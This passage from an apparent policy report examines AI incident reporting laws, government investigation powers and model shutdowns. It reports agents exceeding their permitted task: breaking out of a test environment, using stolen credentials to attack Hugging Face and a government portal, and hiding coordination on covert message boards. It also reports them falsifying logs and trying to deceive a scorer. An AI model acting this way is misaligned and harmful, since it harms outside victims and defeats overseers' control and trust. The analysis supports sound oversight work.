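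Their work also shows the limits of outside detection. They counted 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada in May and June, 13 of them attempted attacks, but would not confidently attribute these to OpenAI. In the American case, they could not explain some of the queries without the agents' written reasoning. They could see this much only because the agents had gone through a public archive. If the agents had connected to the websites directly, the only records would probably have been at OpenAI and the agencies.

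When developers are the main source of reports, they also decide which incidents to report first. Altman said OpenAI was prioritising "as best as we can based on severity", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's agents targeted and infiltrated US government websites*. That is a sensible way to work through a backlog, but OpenAI may judge severity differently from a government. For example, a government agency might consider the use of someone else's login serious even if the AI agent retrieved only public data.

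### What the law requires companies to report

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required incident reports from developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta refused. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do the same from 1 January 2027.

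| Rule | Reportable incident | Deadline | Recipient | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model, or from theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | The developer discovers the incident |
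| New York RAISE Act | Closely follows California's definition | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No fixed starting point |
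| EU Code of Practice | The Act's categories, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for the rest | The same as under the Act | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

California's threshold is very high. A "catastrophic risk" is a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight. The deception clause has no minimum number of casualties, but it covers only a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during tests designed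 to provoke it.

New York nearly adopted a broader rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, though New York kept a much shorter reporting deadline.

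The June 2025 version also counted the deadline from a "reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. The governor's office described the signed law as allowing 72 hours from "determining" that one had. The difference matters if a company spends weeks validating its facts, as OpenAI did. Such a company could argue that it had determined nothing until it finished, but it would struggle to deny that it had a reasonable belief before then.

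The EU Code deals best with incomplete information. A developer files a short first report, updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The Code also covers a model's whole life, including development, which is when the Medicare incident happened.

No federal statute requires an AI developer to report an AI incident as such. The nearest equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which directs CISA to write a rule requiring critical infrastructure companies to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours. The duty falls on the company that suffers the incident, so if an AI agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report it and might not know that an AI agent was responsible. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has said that developers must disclose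 incidents immediately, but it has not cited a statute that requires this.

### The rules applied to the Medicare dates

The table assumes that each rule applied to OpenAI in the summer of 2026. It uses 12 August, the date by which the company had documented the incident, as the day the company knew about it. The last two columns also assume that the incident was reportable.

| Rule | Reportable? | Latest date for a report | Days after the agent got in | Days before the actual email |
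|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | 27 August | 70 | 14 |
| New York RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | 15 August | 58 | 26 |
| EU AI Act | Probably not | No fixed date | – | – |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably, as a cybersecurity breach | 17 August | 60 | 24 |

California's law would not have required OpenAI to report this incident. Nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing published about the case suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI. New York's amended law almost certainly wouldn't have required a report either. The legislature's earlier version might have applied, because nobody had asked the agent to break in, but a lawyer would have disputed whether reading statistics files was evidence of a risk of critical harm.

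The EU's rules come closest to requiring a report. An agent entered a government server without permission, which is a cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense. But the Code's five-day deadline applies only to serious breaches, and Services Australia rated the impact as low, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to report. A developer might report anyway to protect its reputation, but the Australian government would then be relying on the developer's goodwill.

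Even a report that met every deadline would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office rather than to the Australian government. The California office may pass reports to the state's governor and legislature, other state agencies and the federal government, but SB 53 does not list foreign governments. The AI Office could warn Australia, though the Code does not require the developer to do so. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to tell the victim, which in this case was the only party that could take the portal offline.

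When the reporting clock starts matters even more than how long the deadline is. Of the 84 days between the break-in and the email, 55 passed before OpenAI knew. If New York's 72-hour rule had covered the incident and OpenAI had followed it, Australia would still have heard 58 days after the break-in. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to three would have saved 12 days, while noticing the agent in June would have saved almost eight weeks.

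Legislators could instead count the deadline from the incident itself, but it could then pass before the company knows there is anything to report. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have broken the law on 21 June without knowing it. This rule would punish slow detection, but it would also give companies a reason to hide old incidents they discover, because reporting one would mean admitting a violation.

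A reporting deadline that starts only when a company learns of an incident gives the company a reason not to look. A company that never searches its logs never has anything to report, while OpenAI, which spends heavily on searching, has had to make repeated embarrassing disclosures. Discovery by outsiders offsets this a little, since a company that chose not to look could still read about its agents in a report from Transluce.

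A better remedy is to require monitoring as well as reporting. Kwon told the Australian hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it should not. He said this allowed OpenAI to warn the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. One case described by the company itself is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above. According to Bot Mutiny, the obligations Australia is considering include security controls at every stage of development as well as rapid notification.

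It is harder to decide how low to set the threshold. If Australia makes all misaligned behaviour reportable, it would catch another case like the Medicare one, but possibly thousands of trivial ones too. Services Australia needed nine days to get one email to the prime minister's office, so a large number of reports could make delays worse unless a dedicated team sorted them. Setting a low threshold for telling the affected organisation and a higher one for telling a regulator would avoid some of these reports reaching the government. Australia has yet to settle the details, including how long companies will have to report.

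### Voluntary channels

American agencies have tried to get the same information by making voluntary reporting easier. In January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, a guide for companies that want to tell the government about AI-related cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. It contains checklists of what to report, such as how the company detected the problem and which systems it affected. The playbook also explains how CISA checks the information and shares it with others.

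The playbook grew out of two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary incident. These exercises can reveal flaws in a plan, such as an unmonitored inbox, before a real incident occurs. CISA held the first exercise in June 2024 at a Microsoft office in Virginia and the second that September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. The second scenario involved an AI-related incident at a financial company.

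The playbook mostly covers attacks on AI systems. A developer whose own agent has broken into someone else's website can still use the playbook to report the incident, but it would be reporting its own misconduct, which is less comfortable than warning others about a hacker. The control-incident practices that CISA, the NSA and NIST published in October 2026 cover this situation directly, but they are also voluntary.

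In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also told the Department of Homeland Security to set up a permanent centre for sharing such information, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), in collaboration with CAISI and the national cyber director. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already have similar centres, where competitors warn one another about attacks. An AI version could quickly spread a warning among a dozen developers. It could also help agencies such as the Education Department recognise the traces that agents leave, if developers were willing to share them.

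Companies are more willing to share information when doing so can't be used against them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from lawsuits over sharing technical signs of a cyber threat, shields what they share from public records requests, and exempts the sharing from antitrust law. But Congress wrote the law to last ten years and let it lapse on 30 September 2025. It revived the law that November and later extended it to 30 September 2026. With renewals this short, a cautious company can't assume it will be protected when an incident occurs.

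The 2015 law also fits AI incidents imperfectly. It protects "cyber threat indicators", such as descriptions of a vulnerability or of a method for defeating a security control. OpenAI's description of the flaw in the Medicare portal would probably have qualified. An investigator would also want an account of how the company had trained and supervised the agent, which might not qualify.

Governments have also begun to set up channels with each other. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese government system, the US government could use the channel to explain quickly what had happened, before China took it for a deliberate attack. But in the Medicare case, OpenAI took 55 days to learn what its agent had done, and until then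 the US government would have had nothing to pass on.

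## Can a government establish for itself what went wrong?

After a government hears about an AI incident, it still has to find out why it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. This attack is a good case for judging whether a government can find the cause, because so much about it is public. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved party's systems on their own, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI and outside reviewers, none of them government agencies, have published 128 pages about it.

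### What happened

In early July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and the other was an unreleased research model trained to be unusually persistent. The test, called ExploitGym, gives each agent a piece of software and a known flaw to exploit. OpenAI turned off its usual cyber safeguards and ran the agents in an environment that should have kept them off the internet and away from one another.

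Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, and the company missed several chances to act. On 27 June, according to OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using an internal software repository as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the repository. They took it offline and tightened security. When the company resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

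The next day, agents set up a new message board and got onto the internet, where they found Hugging Face users' login credentials. From 11 to 13 July, they worked their way into the platform's live systems. They ran their own code there and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the attack, cut the agents off and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alarm prompted OpenAI's staff to investigate, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents only when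 they compared evidence, and OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) relays a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed its agents' hacking only after someone had notified the FBI.

OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. The same day METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do and how they behave, published a longer one written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that some 700 of them joined the attack. The research model powered about 95 percent of the agents involved. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway, partly because they were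 generally inclined to help their peers.

METR's report also changed the explanation of the attack. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. METR found that they had done so mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. A defect in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible to solve in the intended way. These agents had found another way to produce the required answers, but believed that the scorer would check how they had done it.

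A developer that believed the first explanation might only guard its answer keys better. If METR's explanation is right, the developer should also remove impossible tasks and worry about agents that try to deceive whatever is grading them. So the outside review was useful, even though OpenAI controlled much of it.

### The terms of the outside review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood for the review, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported, and set the period it covered as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The agreement left out three topics from METR's own recently published list of what an independent investigation should cover: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training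 had produced the behaviour. The reviewers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to fix the problems.

OpenAI told the reviewers it had chosen 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. But agents seized more of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. Some of them ran on a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, though the company says the two models had different later training. The events of 19 July might have been the most useful part of the story for a government deciding how much to worry about Astra, but no outside reviewer has reported on them.

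Three reviewers worked at OpenAI's offices. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out that this set was incomplete, the company supplied nearly 1,200, chosen with a simpler and broader search. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The reviewers also had the contents of the main message board and spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They estimate that their transcripts captured a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

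OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report except descriptions of the review's scope and terms. A private version included more than 100 excerpts of agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in public, so the reviewers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model. METR says the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

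METR admits in a footnote that its reviewers knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. The reviewers stand by their conclusions, but a government inspector with a legal right of entry would not have had to worry about being invited back.

Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar complained to Altman about "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access". He is right about the terms, but the reviewers got more records than OpenAI had first offered, and they published findings that embarrassed the company.

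### What the government did

The government's part is much harder to trace. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities and been transparent with them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

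OpenAI's technical report on the incident credits the company's outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and the vendor of the compromised software for their part in the response, but no government agency. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that in September Senator Chris Van Hollen was still calling on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. Agencies may have done more in private, but the detailed public explanations of the attack come from the companies and from reviewers OpenAI invited.

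OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers, so it may be able to withhold the firm's findings if an agency later asks for them. Companies often arrange breach investigations this way because legal privilege may then protect the results from regulators and courts.

### Why the logs are not enough

Even if an agency had obtained everything METR saw, it would have had trouble reading it all. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. If the transcripts averaged just one million tokens each, one person reading full time would need about 30 years to read them.

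The reviewers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no deliberate lies by the agents but could not rule them out. It did find ordinary mistakes. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

The work also depended on OpenAI, which had to lift the cyber filters that initially hindered the analysis and raise the limits on how much text the reviewers could process. Hugging Face had run into similar trouble in July, when proprietary models refused to help with forensic work and it turned to a Chinese model. The $400,000 that METR's analysis would have cost is 4% of CAISI's annual budget.

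Agents had also falsified some of the records. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, they had made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The cases the reviewers found were small and obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to find. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the system that they could probably have altered the board. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but an agency would probably need OpenAI's help to make that kind of judgement.

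The reviewers also could not test the research model thought to be mainly responsible. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was sensible containment, but it prevented the reviewers from rerunning the test with one condition changed to see what had caused the behaviour. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have been a poor substitute, since it is a different model and has safeguards that OpenAI had switched off for the test.

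Secrecy about training methods also makes it harder for a government to establish what went wrong. If an agency promises to keep trade secrets confidential, a company has less reason to withhold them. But outsiders could not check the agency's conclusions without seeing the evidence, so the public would have to trust the agency instead of the company.

Privacy was hardly an issue in this case, because the logs came from tests and OpenAI found no impact on its customers' data. It would be a much bigger obstacle if criminals used a commercial model to attack a hospital. An investigator could ask for the records of one suspicious account, but to find out whether other accounts had taken part, someone would have to search the conversations of many innocent people.

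### Who can compel a company to answer?

Several authorities can demand evidence from a frontier developer, but none has the specific task of explaining AI incidents. Each examines an incident in terms of the law it enforces.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can require documents, written answers and testimony when it suspects unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the inquiry covers all three organizations.

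On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By 4 November it had announced no action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

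An FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency is looking for possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. No one has shown that the attack on Hugging Face harmed OpenAI's customers. The FTC can reasonably ask whether OpenAI misled people about how safe its products are, but the answer may reveal little about why 700 agents attacked another company. FTC inquiries also often end in a settlement or without any announcement, with no public account of the causes.

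In September, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Reuters that reviews of the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, Infobae reported. This is hard to reconcile with METR's findings. OpenAI's instructions permitted the agents to exploit only one specified flaw, and the agents discussed this limit at length before breaking it. Ferguson may have had other incidents in mind, or the requests that agents sent one another, which some of them may have taken as instructions. Either way, an agency needs technical staff who can debate how to interpret the logs.

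Congress can issue subpoenas, but its members usually begin with letters. House members asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by 24 August, and the company provided some of them a week late. On 9 September Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October. He objected that OpenAI had redacted important details about the research model and that the reviewers could not query it, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. OpenAI's spokesperson replied to the senators' inquiries by pointing to the company's already published report. So far, the public has learned much more from METR's voluntary review than from these requests.

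Criminal investigators have stronger tools, including search warrants and grand jury subpoenas. But the main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Prosecutors could therefore have trouble identifying a crime, let alone a defendant. Grand juries also work in secret, so the public may learn nothing from a criminal investigation that ends without charges.

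On paper, the European Commission's powers fit the problem best. Under the EU AI Act, it can require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over documents and information. If these are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

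These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. They also have a gap, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. OpenAI says it never intended to release its research model, so it could argue that the Commission may examine GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered about 5 percent of the agents, but not the research model, which powered nearly all the rest.

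### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2022, the US Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board under an executive order to explain incidents rather than punish anyone. The board brought together federal officials and private security experts. It completed three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 breach at Microsoft.

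The Microsoft review is the closest precedent for an AI incident involving a hosted model. Hackers linked to China had used a stolen digital key to break into email accounts on Microsoft's servers, affecting 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it was paying Microsoft for extra logs, but only Microsoft could investigate how the hackers had obtained the key.

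The board could not compel Microsoft to cooperate, but the company cooperated anyway. After about eight months, the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate. The board also got Microsoft to correct a public statement that the hackers had probably taken the key from a file created when a system crashed. Microsoft later told the board that it had no evidence of this, but left the explanation on its website for months. It made the correction in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly.

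But the board never established how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft did not know, and a subpoena would not have helped.

The board had weaknesses that did not show in this case. It had no subpoena power, so a company less dependent on government contracts might have refused to take part. The Biden administration asked Congress to grant that power, but Congress did not. The executive order had required the board to begin with the SolarWinds espionage campaign, one of the worst breaches of federal agencies on record, but it reviewed Log4j instead. Some of its members worked for competitors of companies it might investigate. And because no statute protected the board, the Department of Homeland Security was able to dismiss all its members in January 2025, during their review of Chinese hacking at American telephone companies.

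### Would a subpoena help?

CNAS has proposed a review board for AI that would have subpoena power. The Hugging Face case provides a test of the idea because METR was specific about what it lacked.

| What the reviewers lacked | Why | Would a subpoena help? |
|---|---|---|
| Records from before 26 June and after 13 July | OpenAI set the dates | Yes |
| The research model's training history | The agreed questions left it out | Yes, but OpenAI's staff would have to explain the records |
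| A working copy of the research model | OpenAI had locked it away | Only if the board could also order OpenAI to run it under supervision |
| The final say over what to publish | OpenAI could redact non-public information | Yes, if the board wrote its own report, though it would still have to protect trade secrets |
| Complete and reliable logs | System resets erased some activity, and agents faked some records | No |
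| Time to read everything | There was far too much | No; the board would need money, staff and AI tools |

Subpoena power would mainly have widened the review, which would have been valuable because the training history and the events of 19 July may matter more for future models than the attack itself. But a board would also need the authority to have a model run under supervision, which an ordinary demand for documents doesn't cover. It would also have to act quickly or rely on a rule that companies preserve evidence, because a company can only hand over what it has kept.

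Such a board would be hard to staff because there are so few frontier developers. Most people who can interpret a million-token agent transcript work for one of them, or did until recently. The board might not understand the transcripts without these people, but if it were made up of them, its conflicts of interest could be worse than its predecessor's.

The main objection to the proposal is that companies become less candid when the law forces them to talk. METR's experience partly supports this. Its reviewers reached an agreement with OpenAI nine days after the company linked its agents to the attack. They could ask researchers informal questions, and OpenAI later volunteered more records than it had planned to share. The FTC's demands arrived in October, three months after the attack, and a company's lawyers will review every answer to such demands. The FTC has also included METR in its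 inquiry, which could make other reviewers hesitate to volunteer.

The problem is worse because Ferguson, who runs the FTC, also co-chairs the presidential working group that has told AI companies to report incidents immediately. A prompt report could therefore end up as evidence in an FTC case.

Companies that cooperated voluntarily have not been fully candid either. OpenAI decided which dates the reviewers could examine and which details they could publish. Microsoft cooperated with the review board but still left an explanation on its website that it could not support.

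Aviation offers a way to reduce the conflict. The US National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence after a plane crash, but federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Manufacturers and airlines supply its investigations with engineers who know the aircraft. People injured in a crash can still sue and rely on the underlying facts, so helping the investigation does not give the manufacturer immunity. A similar board for AI could have OpenAI's researchers explain the logs while its own investigators choose the questions and write the report.

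Congress would have to create such a board by statute to give it subpoena power and restrict the use of its reports in court. A statute would also make it harder for an administration to dismiss the board's members during an investigation.

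## Can a government make a company stop or restrict a model?

An investigation can take months, but a government may need to stop a model within hours. The government could ask for several measures, some much less disruptive than switching the model off. The table assumes a hosted model.

| Order | Who can carry it out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off one user | Developer; a cloud company, for customers it serves | The user may open another account |
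| Withdraw one function, such as web access or help with hacking | Developer; customers can switch off tools on their own systems | Disconnecting a tool is easy, but removing a skill the model has learned is hard, so developers rely on filters that users may get around |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Developer, if it still has the old version and hardware to run it on | Customers' software may not work well with the old version, which may also have the same fault |
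| Suspend the model | Developer; a cloud company, for the copies it hosts | Everyone who depends on the model loses it |
| Halt training | Developer; a cloud company could shut off the computers | Outsiders can hardly tell whether training has really stopped |

Unless a government runs its own copy of a model, it has to persuade or compel a company to stop or restrict the model. In June 2026 the US government did so with two of the world's most capable models.

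### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

Fable 5 is a version of the more powerful Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Days after Anthropic launched both models, at 5.21pm on Friday 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Department telling it to stop giving any foreign national access to either one. The ban applied inside the United States and abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

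Commerce therefore ordered a restriction on foreigners, and Anthropic turned it into a worldwide suspension because it had no narrower way to comply.

The warning came from Amazon, whose security researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon competes with Anthropic, but is also a major investor in it and supplies some of its computing power. Officials first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The letter arrived after about 24 hours of hurried discussions, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026).

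The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could help someone operate a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the government's concern in detail. The company had seen a demonstration in which the jailbroken model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

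If Anthropic was right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another company's model. Rasser notes that it is unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's claim.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on releases of these and future models, and report malicious activity. Neither side explained what technical changes Anthropic had made, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether 18 days without the models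 made anyone safer, but the government obtained promises that covered much more than one jailbreak.

The episode also seems to have made the government's requests harder to refuse. In late June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government asked it to. OpenAI was not under an export-control order, but it had just seen Anthropic receive one. OpenAI said that such oversight should not become the long-term default. Altman said he didn't mind extensive safety testing, but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

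### Was the order lawful?

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which requires a single company to get a licence for a certain kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Commerce had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China but, according to Rozenshtein, had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

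The letter's restriction was broader than the rule it cited. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. But it restricted all foreign nationals, and it did not explain what military intelligence use the models made possible.

Using a hosted model probably does not count as an export either. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But someone who asks Fable 5 a question sees only the answer, not the weights or the source code. In 2016 the Commerce Department explained that the mere ability to access a technology is not a release of it, and it has classified cloud computing as a service that these rules do not cover. In January 2026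 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

Commerce could reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. It could also argue that some answers, such as those that would help with a cyberattack, are themselves controlled technology. Rozenshtein thinks this second argument might work for dangerous answers. But to justify cutting off every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

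Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving the legal question unsettled.

Anthropic obeyed anyway, so even a legally doubtful order can stop a model quickly. But an export control would be an unreliable way to contain an incident, because it gives the government no power over American users. This order shut the models down for everyone only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could comply with the same order and keep serving Americans, including any criminals.

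### The other American powers

CISA can quickly order federal civilian agencies to disconnect a product by issuing an emergency directive or a binding operational directive. In December 2020, it ordered them to disconnect SolarWinds network software that had been compromised in an espionage campaign. It could do the same with a frontier model. These directives do not apply to the developer, its private customers, or the armed forces' own systems.

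The Defense Production Act of 1950 is better suited to making companies do things than to making them stop. Title I lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work, as the Congressional Research Service explains, while Title III lets him offer loans, purchases and subsidies. He could perhaps use Title I to make a developer prioritise an urgent repair. Title I also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A lawyer might try to stretch this power to cover taking computing power away from a dangerous model, but that would be a new use of the law. The president could not use the Act to seize the model, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

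The Act's powers are also temporary. Most of them lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived them and then moved their expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend them for another five years. Congress seems to have renewed at least some of them, because on 22 October President Trump invoked the Act to offer financial incentives for oil projects, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. This is good evidence that the financing powers are in force, but weaker evidence that Title I is.

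The National Emergencies Act would not by itself let a president suspend a model. It governs how a president declares an emergency, and a declaration lets the president use powers that Congress has put in other laws, so one of those laws would have to allow the suspension. Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action* describes a typical example. Trump's declaration of an energy emergency served as the basis for later subsidies, but he had to make the findings and waivers that authorised them under the Defense Production Act.

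The law usually suggested for restricting a model is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. It lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but only in an emergency involving a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. If foreign hackers were using an American model, the president could plausibly order its developer to cut them off. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But when OpenAI's agents broke out of an American test and into Hugging Face, an American company, there was no obvious foreign threat.

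Even when there is a foreign threat, the statute exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. Partly for this reason, Harvard Law Review considers the statute a weaker basis for the Fable 5 order than export control. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs Trump had imposed with emergency powers. Legion's lawsuit relied on the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic and political importance. A court that applied the doctrine to AI could reject most attempts to find a shutdown power in an old statute.

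Consumer-protection law can restrict a product more directly. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models that it had built with users' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance. Both companies agreed to these terms in settlements. If a frontier developer refused to settle, the FTC would have to show, in a case that could take years, that the developer had deceived consumers or done them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid.

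A federal court can issue a temporary order within days or hours. The FTC, a state attorney general or a company under attack could ask for one, and a judge could limit it to a single function or user. The judge would want evidence that the case was likely to succeed and that waiting would cause harm that money could not later repair. During the July attack, Hugging Face could not have supplied this evidence, or even named the right defendant, because it didn't know whose agents were attacking it.

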